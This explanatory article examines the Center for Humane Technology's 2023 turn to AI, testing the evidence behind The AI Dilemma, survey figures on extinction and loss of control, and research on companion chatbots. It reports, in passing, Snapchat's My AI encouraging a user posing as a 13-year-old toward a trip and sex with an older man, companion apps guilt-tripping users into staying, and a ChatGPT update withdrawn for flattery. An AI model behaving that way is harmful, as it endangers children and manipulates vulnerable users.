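# Your Undivided Attention in 2023: how the Center for Humane Technology's podcast turned to AI

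## Why did a podcast about social media turn to AI?

*Your Undivided Attention* is a podcast about what technology does to people and societies. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit, has produced it since 2019, and two of CHT's founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, host it. For its first years the show mostly criticised social media. In 2023 it turned to artificial intelligence. It released an episode called "Synthetic Humanity" on 16 February and *The AI Dilemma*, a talk on the risks of deploying AI fast, on 24 March. It then hosted a series of guests on AI governance and catastrophic risk.

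Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, where he thought about how a company ought to steer the attention of billions of people. He left and co-founded Time Well Spent, the campaign that grew into CHT. Raskin, an interface designer, devised infinite scroll in 2006. It loads more material whenever a reader nears the bottom of a page, and he has since said he regrets it. Since 2017 he has also worked on the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses AI to decode animal communication. Both men are best known from *The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's 2020 Netflix documentary, whose main subject is Harris. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, introducing the hosts' talk in March 2023, put the film's audience at 100 million, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

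The film and the podcast share one theory. People have only so many waking hours, and companies that live on advertising earn more the longer people stay, so each company has to match whatever its rivals have found to hold them. On this theory, addiction, outrage and polarisation are by-products of a race that no company can leave on its own. Harris was already describing this as an AI problem in 2018, when he told a conference that addiction is "basically AI pointed at our brains", as Nusca (2018) reported in *It’s Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*. The theory explains well why feeds are hard to put down, but it does much less to establish how much teenage depression or political division they cause, which researchers still dispute. Harris overreached in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), when he said that everything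 CHT predicted about social media came true.

### The calls from inside the labs

Harris says he turned to AI because people asked him to. In the 2026 interview, he says that friends who had moved to AI companies called him in January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT came out. They told him that a jump in capability was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the race between the companies was out of control. He wondered why the people who had spent a decade on AI safety could not raise the alarm themselves, and concluded that their policy papers were not leading to action. In the March 2023 talk, he compared the calls to getting one in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He said Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people, many of them in the industry.

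All of this rests on the hosts' word. Neither account names a caller, so outsiders can't check the claims, though anonymity is what one would expect if the callers feared for their jobs. The details have also changed. In March 2023 Harris spoke of "dozens and dozens and dozens of phone calls" with the top AI safety people he and Raskin knew. By 2026 the account was that the two had "interviewed the top 100 people in AI", all in January 2023. The Center for Humane Technology's later retrospective, *The AI Dilemma*, dates the insiders' approach to the spring.

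Who the hosts talked to matters much more than the dates. Their sources were safety researchers they happened to know and insiders worried enough to call them, so the sample was made up of people alarmed about AI. Describing them as "the top 100 people in AI" makes them sound like a sample of the whole field.

The calls probably don't fully explain the turn to AI either. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) records that Raskin made a music video with AI tools and published it in early 2022. He told the March audience that he was trying to explain image generators to reporters in January 2022, a year before the calls. Harris's views changed more. He recalls going to a conference of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with AI risk, in about 2015, and being annoyed that they worried about a hypothetical runaway AI when a real one, social media, already existed.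 He now says he was wrong about that. The notes to "Synthetic Humanity", published about a month after the calls, do not mention insiders, and the episode applies the attention theory to a new product.

### What "Synthetic Humanity" argued

The product was the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Its parameters are numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Specifically, the algorithm lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, xₜ. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

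The Center for Humane Technology's *Synthetic Humanity* (2023) gives a short version of this, calling ChatGPT "an incredibly sophisticated word predictor" that is not knowledgeable. That description treats the training task as a limit on what the trained model can do. Three weeks later Raskin was telling audiences that "stochastic parrot", a common put-down for such systems, undersold them. The notes also omit that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. Including this would have helped the hosts' case, because rewarding a model for answers people like can teach it to flatter them. OpenAI had to withdraw an update in April 2025 because it did this.

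Two of the technical claims need correcting. According to the notes, ChatGPT trained on 45 terabytes of text. That number comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where it is the size of a web archive before filtering. OpenAI kept about 570 gigabytes of the archive, so the episode's figure is nearly eighty times the amount of web text actually used. ChatGPT also ran on a successor, GPT-3.5, whose training data OpenAI has not described. The second claim, also from the notes, is that "the technology behind GPT-3" predicted the shapes of proteins. This is defensible only if "technology" means neural networks in general. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that made the breakthrough in 2020, learned from known protein structures and comparisons of related proteins, and GPT-3 had no part in it. Meta's ESMFold of 2022 fits the claim better because it relies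 on a language model trained on protein sequences, but a listener could easily have concluded that a chatbot predicts protein shapes.

Neither error affects the main argument, which is about relationships. The hosts say people change their minds and habits most through someone they love or a friend who introduces them to a new idea. They call empathy "the biggest backdoor to the human mind", referring to a hidden way around a computer's security. A machine that converses well and remembers its user can imitate such a friend. It could run love scams, write persuasive emails in the user's own style, or promote a political candidate. If companies keep the old business model, they will compete to supply the relationship that people find hardest to leave, as they once competed to supply the feed. By March the hosts were calling this a "race to intimacy".

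The step from imitation to influence is the weakest. The notes say AI is far more persuasive than social media but offer no measurement. The step from business model to competition is much stronger, because it depends only on lonely people spending time with a chatbot and somebody profiting from that time.

### Three remedies

CHT's first suggestion was to keep AI from using engagement-maximising tools on people. Points and streaks are easy to recognise. A warm tone is harder to classify because it can serve both the user and the company, and there is no guidance in the notes on when it counts as an engagement-maximising tool.

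They also back an AI safety agency, "as Congressman Ted Lieu recently proposed". Lieu, a California Democrat, had argued for a federal agency in a *New York Times* essay that January. He was more cautious than the notes suggest, because he wanted a commission to work out first what the agency should look like.

The most original idea was to test AI systems on "synthetic humans" before releasing them to real ones, watching what happens to the simulated people over the course of a relationship. In support, the notes recommend *Out of One, Many*, a paper by Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues. Argyle's team gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to American surveys (age, race, party and so on), had it answer as each person, and compared its answers with theirs. The two often matched closely, both on how people voted and on the words they used about the two parties.

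That is evidence that a model can reproduce what a group thinks at one moment. CHT's test requires a simulated fourteen-year-old who changes over six months of nightly conversation as a real one would, which the paper doesn't address. The simulation would be hard to check, because that would mean exposing real teenagers to the system being tested. A more modest version of the test has since become ordinary practice. Anthropic's 2025 testing tool, Petri, uses one model to play the user and another to judge how the system being tested behaves. It measures the chatbot's conduct but not its effects on the user.

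### Artificial intimacy

The podcast returned to the subject on 17 August 2023 with the psychotherapist Esther Perel, whose worry differs from the hosts'. The Center for Humane Technology's *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023) summarizes her view that people learn who they are through friction and failure with others, and that a life of mostly virtual connections removes this practice. According to the summary, which cites no study for this, users of therapy bots often report breakthroughs but may be lowering their expectations to what the machine can give. That November, the sociologist Sherry Turkle put the objection more sharply in *Artificial Intimacy* (2023), arguing that chatbots offer "pretend empathy" because they have never lived a human life and feel nothing about what people tell them.

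If the problem is the business model, an AI companion whose maker earns nothing from extra hours of use would be fine, and regulation can target incentives. But if Turkle is right, even the best-behaved companion is still a fake. CHT has mostly made the first argument while drawing on the emotional appeal of the second.

*People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI*, a later episode by Harris, Barcay and Raskin, describes therapy and companionship as the most common use of AI. That is very likely wrong. KQED cites a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use a chatbot and that searching for information is among the most common purposes. OpenAI's own 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations found that about 2 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. With so many users, though, 2 percent of messages still involves a lot of people.

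The evidence on how AI companions affect their users is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least over a week. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Another of De Freitas's studies comes closest to what the hosts predicted. It found that when users of popular companion apps said goodbye, the apps often tried to keep them talking by making them feel guilty or offering a hook, and experiments showed that such replies worked. This is a clear example of maximising engagement, though it doesn't show lasting harm.

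### Companion chatbots in court and in law

The most serious allegations have come in lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. CHT, which produces the podcast, advised her lawyers on the technology. The podcast also devoted an episode to the case, which is listed in Chartable's *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy (rerun)* (2023).

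In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned its defects, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. This reasoning matches CHT's view that technology should be judged by its design rather than its content. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, and the case ended in October 2026 without any court testing the reasoning further. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October.

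Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits may explain only part of this. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, it blamed high development costs. The product still exists. A buyer won the app at auction in December, along with 21 million user accounts, though state regulators were resisting the sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

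Attention has meanwhile moved to general-purpose chatbots. Eight state attorneys general, at least, have accepted the hosts' analogy. They sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their accusations echo those Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media.

State legislatures have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state laws, three in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement features and emotional dependency. These measures match CHT's first proposal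 from February 2023, except that they cover only minors.

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thinks the analogy between social media and chatbots is the problem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy social media rules that never worked, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. This is a good objection to bans but a weaker one to limits on engagement features, which hardly any state had tried on social media before chatbots arrived. Companies have been trying to get some of their key products exempted from the new rules, as McQue (2026) reported in September in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

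## What did The AI Dilemma argue, and did its evidence support it?

Harris and Raskin gave the talk on 9 March 2023 to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later, so the talk is about earlier systems, although the podcast notes open with GPT-4. The podcast episode came out on 24 March. The same day, the *New York Times* ran an essay by the hosts and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which the Center for Humane Technology lists as "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". It argues that culture depends on language, so machines that master language gain influence over everything built on it. The video followed on 5 April, and a copy of its page, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), shows about 3.4 million views and a list of sources.

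### Three rules and two contacts

The talk starts from three rules: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if the racers don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. Harris and Raskin illustrate the first rule with privacy. They say Americans needed no legal right to it until mass-produced cameras arrived, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis then had to devise one. A 22-minute episode on 6 April, Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight* (2023), covered the rules again for people who build technology.

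The rule that a race without coordination ends in tragedy is too strong. Makers of hard drives and solar panels have raced each other for decades, to nearly everyone's benefit. A race goes wrong when a company keeps the gains from moving first while other people bear most of the harm, and the rule leaves that condition out.

The hosts argue from the history of social media, which they call humanity's first contact with AI. They blame the race for attention for harms as serious as a "breakdown of democracy". By the time people noticed the damage, they say, elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, which made the platforms very hard to regulate. They call generative AI the second contact and want rules in place before people depend on it in the same way. Someone who doubts how much damage social media did can still accept this point, because it only requires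 that rules get harder to write once people depend on a product.

Raskin then explains why progress in AI sped up. Vision, speech and language used to be separate fields with separate methods. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that learns which parts of a sequence matter to which others. The same design can treat an image as a sequence of patches, or a sound as a sequence of slices, and learn to predict a missing piece. Raskin extends this to DNA and brain scans, and concludes that an advance in one part of AI is now an advance in every part. The hosts call the resulting systems Golem-class AI, after the initials of "generative large language multi-modal model" and the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life.

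That account describes the field's direction well, but it fits the talk's own demonstrations less well. The studies that rebuilt pictures from brain scans generated them with diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. The system that located people by Wi-Fi relied mainly on convolutional networks, an older design. A third brain-scan study did use a language model to recover the gist of what people were hearing or watching, but it needed about sixteen hours of recordings from each volunteer, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. Raskin mentioned none of this when he predicted that dream decoding would begin within a couple of years.

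The next claim is that AI makes stronger AI, whereas "nukes don't make stronger nukes". The main evidence is a 2022 Google paper, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. It describes a model that answered each question many times and was then trained on its own reasoning for the most common answer. The model's score on school maths problems rose from 74 to 82 percent. The gain is real but far from the "double exponential" that the hosts describe, because a majority vote can't fix what the model usually gets wrong. Still, the claim was a better forecast than this evidence justified. Raskin also guessed that OpenAI had built Whisper, its transcription system, to turn videos and podcasts into training text. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

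The hosts imagined the same loop applied to persuasion. In "AlphaPersuade", two copies of a model would practise persuading each other, as DeepMind's AlphaGo practised Go, until they were better at it than any human. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a model trained this way would learn to persuade copies of itself, and that skill might not carry over to people.

### The Snapchat demonstration

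The argument ends with the race to deploy AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with two and a half years for Instagram. Microsoft had just put its chatbot in the Windows taskbar. Harris added that people building AI outnumber those working on its safety by 30 to one, but the video's source list has no entry for that figure.

The most memorable example was My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had pinned to the top of users' friend lists. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old who had met a man 18 years older on the app and was about to go on a surprise trip out of state with him. The chatbot replied that it sounded like fun. When Raskin brought up sex, it mentioned safety and waiting until ready, then offered tips for making the occasion special. It never warned the child or suggested telling an adult.

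This one conversation was enough to show that Snap's safeguards had missed an obvious danger, though not how often this happened. Harris linked it prematurely to Snapchat's 100 million young users, since only paying subscribers had My AI in March. Snap gave it to everyone in April. In October, Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed My AI's privacy risks, particularly to children. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap redid the assessment.

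Raskin said the exchange "speaks to the emergent capabilities" of these systems. It seems to me more like a failure to infer what most adults would have grasped from the second message.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Harris opened by saying that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI. He asked whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it those odds of crashing. The Center for Humane Technology lists the figure first among the episode's takeaways.

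It comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and that 738 replied, some only in part. The group repeated the survey in late 2023 with researchers who had published at six venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies. Both surveys asked about extinction in several ways and gave each version to a random subset of respondents.

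| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers, median | 2023: answers, median |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559, 5% | 2,704, 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149, 5% | 1,321, 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162, 10% | 661, 10% |

Harris's wording matches the question about control. A median of 10 percent means that at least half of those who answered gave 10 percent or more, so his claim is true of the 162 people who answered in 2022 and the 661 who answered a year later. It fails on the other questions. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and in 2023, 38 percent did. The question about control also covered disempowerment, which Harris left out, so his figure would have included a researcher who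 expected AI to take over the world but leave humans alive.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate, 10 percent, was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests this could be due to chance, since different people answered each version of the question, or to the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one. The gap appeared again in 2023 with four times as many answers, which makes chance less plausible. The wording probably inflated the number Harris chose.

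The *New York Times* essay kept the reference to disempowerment but made other mistakes. It described the respondents as more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, but they were conference authors of every rank. It also gave the 10 percent figure for future AI systems in general, for which the median answer was 5 percent.

Some critics overcorrected. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, says the claim isn't true. But 162 randomly assigned people are enough to estimate a half to within about eight percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/162)), if one accepts the pool they came from. The pool is the bigger worry. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her own invitation, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.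 Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. Grace has argued for slowing AI down, in an essay that CHT recommends with its episode on the three rules, but her views don't account for that result.

It is harder to judge how reliable the guesses are. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts know little of the core ideas of AI safety. Aircraft engineers can inspect the plane and consult crash records, but the surveyed researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, not the chatbots people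 were using in March 2023. The hosts could still have made their point with 5 percent, since few people would board a plane with a one in twenty chance of crashing either.

People inside the industry now say such things under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Opinion may also have shifted towards slowing AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey questions differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

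### Emergent abilities

Raskin showed graphs in which models kept failing at arithmetic as they grew and then, "boom", succeeded. His source was *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

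Seven weeks after the talk, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 percent, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. When the Stanford team gave partial credit, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves.

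The hosts couldn't have read this in March, but Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that all-or-nothing scoring may hide gradual improvement. Harris quoted the same paper, through its co-author Jeff Dean, on the lack of compelling explanations for emergence, but omitted the warning.

The Stanford paper doesn't settle the matter, though. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, and a curve that looks smooth afterwards may not help a developer predict when a skill will become useful. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models perform at chance level until their prediction error falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. It is now fairly clear that developers can forecast a model's average prediction error well but its particular skills much less well. That is enough for the hosts' argument, which depends on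 developers being surprised by what they release, even if the skills develop gradually.

### The mind of a nine-year-old

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what somebody else believes. The hosts said that GPT had none in 2018, matched a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost matched a nine-year-old by that November. Their source list cites a news article about research by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who gave language models a test devised for children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but has never seen inside, so the model should infer that she believes the bag contains chocolate. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93 percent of such tasks.

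Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had published a reply in February, before the talk. He made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent. Sam could then see the popcorn, but the model's answer was still that she believed the bag held chocolate. This suggests that the model had learned the usual shape of the puzzle and made little use of what Sam could see.

Kosinski then made his test stricter. In the version he published in 2024, a model got credit for a story only if it solved all eight variants, including ones in which the character's belief is true. The model that had scored 93 percent now scored 20 percent. GPT-4 scored 75 percent, about the level of a six-year-old. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on most of them but struggled to recognise a faux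 pas.

The hosts were wrong about the models of 2022 but roughly right about the direction. They also went beyond the research when they spoke of a child's "strategy level". Kosinski's stories tested only whether a model could predict where a character would look for a lost object, which is different from scheming against the person you are talking to. Raskin was also wrong to say that the ability had gone unnoticed for two years, since the model with the nine-year-old's score was only about three months old.

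### An extinction figure without an extinction argument

Early in the talk, Harris says that its subject is "not the AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people in every area of ability, and Raskin explains that in the apocalypse scenario such a system improves itself and kills everyone. He calls this a real concern but not their subject, which is scams, fake voices, automated hacking, manipulation and the loss of any shared reality.

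Yet the talk opens with the extinction figure and returns to it near the end, and the survey question behind it concerns the loss of control that the speakers set aside. None of the harms discussed in between would plausibly kill everyone. Read charitably, the figure shows how little confidence AI's makers have in their own work. Even so, it makes the talk seem more urgent than its argument about deployment justifies, and listeners could easily leave thinking that half the field expects a chatbot to cause human extinction.

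The proposed remedy has the same mismatch. The hosts mainly ask companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, and Harris says this is "not about stopping the research". Slower deployment would give schools, banks and courts time to adapt to fakes and scams, but it would do little about a system that escapes control inside a laboratory, or about AI that improves AI, which doesn't require a public release.

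### What the hosts asked for

The other requests follow from the comparison with drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, so that citizens don't have to prove it dangerous. Companies would check who is getting access to a powerful model, as banks check their customers. A developer whose model leaks would pay for the damage it does, as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket.

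Liability is the most practical of these, because nobody has to define "safe" in advance. A duty to show safety is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A drug company tests a pill against a named disease, but a chatbot has no fixed list of uses, and according to the talk itself, nobody can know everything a model is able to do. Taken literally, the duty would rule out any release. Slower releases would also need to come with access for independent researchers, because outsiders such as Kosinski found the surprising abilities by experimenting with models that were already available.

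The hosts also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the AI companies, safety experts and civic leaders. Their model was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. After it aired, the broadcaster Ted Koppel moderated a live panel of officials, scientists and writers. Harris says the film, shown in the Soviet Union in 1987, helped produce a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean. That is plausible but hard to measure, and a shared understanding would be harder to reach through a debate about AI than through a film about one well-understood danger.

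Their nuclear history is shaky elsewhere. Raskin says that after entering the nuclear age the world "woke up" and created the United Nations and the Bretton Woods system. But countries agreed on the Bretton Woods system in 1944 and signed the UN Charter in June 1945, both before Hiroshima. Harris's description of public deployment as "above ground testing of AI" is a better comparison, perhaps in ways he didn't intend. The 1963 test ban treaty spared people a lot of radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground and the world's warhead stockpile grew until the mid-1980s.

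### "Won't we just lose to China?"

Harris and Raskin expected this objection. They answered that careless deployment weakens a democracy, as they think social media did, and that a weakened country would lose to China. They also said that the Chinese government was holding back chatbots it couldn't control. China follows American work closely and learns from models that Americans release, they argued, so slower releases would slow China too. American laboratories could keep researching while they delayed releases, and export controls on chips would help preserve their lead.

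The argument about learning from releases conflates releasing a model's parameters with giving the public access to a chatbot. Raskin's example is a language model that Meta shared with researchers 13 days before the talk and that leaked online within days. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run and alter it, but people who use ChatGPT never receive its parameters. The example therefore supports keeping parameters private, but gives much weaker support for slowing the release of chatbots. Rivals can still learn something from a chatbot's answers. Four days after the talk, a Stanford team showed that it could cheaply train a small model on the output of an OpenAI model.

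Chinese caution was unreliable, since a government can change its policy, and Baidu unveiled its own chatbot a week later. The claim about a weakened democracy doesn't account for a threat Harris described earlier in the talk, when he imagined Beijing using TikTok to give every American a filter that imitates Biden's or Trump's voice. If a foreign company can do that, restraint by American companies won't prevent it.

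More fundamentally, the hosts' answer on China conflicts with the rule that uncoordinated races end in tragedy. They want American companies to coordinate with one another, but they expect the race with China to continue and discuss only how to stay ahead. If the rule is right, a comfortable lead only delays the tragedy, so they needed to explain how the United States and China might reach an agreement.

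## How was the talk received, and how have its critics and forecasts fared?

Harris and Raskin gave the talk several times. The Center for Humane Technology presented the slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Steve Wozniak introduced the San Francisco version, which went online. That video had 1.6 million YouTube views by 11 May 2023, according to the Center's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). The Center now puts the figure at 3.6 million.

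Effective altruists, whose worries about runaway AI had once annoyed Harris, found the talk useful. The member who posted it on the movement's main online forum thought it made AI risk easier for a general audience to grasp than any other video, and suggested showing it to people outside the movement. The member also praised the talk's evidence, though it deserved closer scrutiny.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says the talk informed briefings to governors, spurred safety teams inside AI companies to push harder, and introduced ideas such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. The last claim is wrong. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and newspapers had been writing about an AI race between the United States and China for years before the talk. The other two claims are plausible, but CHT doesn't name any of the governors or safety teams.

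There is better evidence that the talk won Harris access. On 20 June 2023 he met President Biden in San Francisco. The press pool's list of participants, published by The American Presidency Project (2023), includes Harris, seven other outside experts and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) counted Harris among Big Tech's loudest critics. Harris told NPR, in an interview transcribed in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), that he talked to Biden mainly about truth, trust and democracy, and that the group did not focus on specific proposals for regulation. The interviewer, who had seen the talk, quoted its extinction figure and asked whether Harris belonged to the worried half of researchers, but he didn't answer yes or no.

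The clearest trace of the talk in Washington is a mistake about chemistry.

### The chemistry claim

The hosts told their audience that these models "have silently taught themselves research grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT was better at it than many AI systems built for the purpose. They said anyone could now ask it how to make nerve gas from supplies at Home Depot, because the industry had "just shipped that ability to over 100 million people".

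On 26 March, two days after the podcast episode came out, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to and that it "decided to teach itself". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* traced the tweet to Harris and Raskin's presentation. The article relied on one unnamed source, but the tweet's wording is so close to the presentation's that the source was probably right.

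Mitchell explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that a chatbot contains no agent that decides to learn something, and that ChatGPT's training data included plenty of writing about chemistry. Murphy answered angrily that he had been using shorthand and that his critics were bullying policymakers away from regulation. Mitchell found this odd, because she and many of the other critics wanted the transparency and accountability Murphy was asking for.

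The claim is based on *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, which the chemist Kevin Jablonka and colleagues had posted a few weeks before the talk. They used GPT-3 to predict, among other things, the properties of molecules and materials and the yields of reactions. They write in the abstract that they adapted the model "by simply prompting" it with questions, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-3 could already answer them.

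It didn't. The published version, Jablonka's *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, says the team fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on chemical questions paired with correct answers. An earlier workshop paper, Jablonka's *Is GPT-3 All You Need for Machine Learning for Chemistry?* (2022), had said the same three months before the talk. One task was to predict whether a mixture of metals would form a single uniform alloy. Fine-tuned on about 50 examples, GPT-3 did roughly as well as a specialised model trained on more than 1,000.

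That surprising result supports the hosts' broader point that text models can be useful in fields nobody built them for. But people taught the model the chemistry it was tested on, and the model wasn't ChatGPT. Predicting an alloy's properties is also very different from giving someone a recipe for nerve gas. More than a year later, the follow-up study *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models* still described current language models' chemical knowledge as limited.

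A better source became available to the hosts within days, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and reported that testers had probed an early version for help with chemical and biological weapons. The testers found that it could save a would-be attacker some research time, but that this alone would not make a weapon possible. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on some of their models because of this kind of risk.

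Mitchell also overstated her case a little. Murphy's statement that "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is true on an ordinary reading, since OpenAI trained a general model on general text. His serious error was the word "decided", which he added himself. Harris and Raskin had said explicitly that their Golems did not have minds or goals.

### What the critics objected to

Veteran technology journalist Steven Levy saw the talk in New York and wrote about it for WIRED under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". He thought it was one-sided and that a moratorium wouldn't work. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his summary that it is "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse".

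The complaint about balance is fair. The hosts did mention benefits, as Raskin had used ChatGPT to build himself a Spanish tutor in 15 minutes and Harris expected AI to produce medical discoveries, but they never considered what would be lost by delaying such benefits. Levy has so far been right about voluntary moratoriums. The talk asked only for slower releases, but Harris then signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter.

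Micah Sifry, who writes about technology and democracy, attacked the hosts' politics in *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*. He thought they credited tools with power that belongs to governments and corporations, and that this conveniently put technologists like themselves at the centre of any solution. He was especially annoyed by their admiration for *The Day After* and the televised panel that followed it. He pointed out that Americans had turned against the arms race before the film aired. A movement for a nuclear freeze had already won ballot initiatives across the country, and a million people had rallied in Central Park in June 1982, well over a year before the broadcast. He called the panel a whitewash. Its members included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and other architects of American nuclear policy.

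Sifry went too far in criticizing the panel, because one member was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who compared the superpowers to two enemies standing in a room awash in gasoline, counting their matches. Sifry also dismissed the survey figure as bogus, overlooking the random assignment of questions. But he was right about the freeze movement, and his point applies to the hosts' plan to persuade leaders and then the public. They had little to say about how the public would make leaders act. Sifry's view shifted somewhat within a week. He still distrusted Harris and Raskin as guides, but he took seriously the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google.

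Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, argues in the Techdirt article that Harris is selling fear itself, whereas OpenAI at least uses it to sell a product. She lists seven marks of an "AI doomer" and says Harris shows them all. They include inventing scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, wanting AI stopped, and asking frightened people for money.

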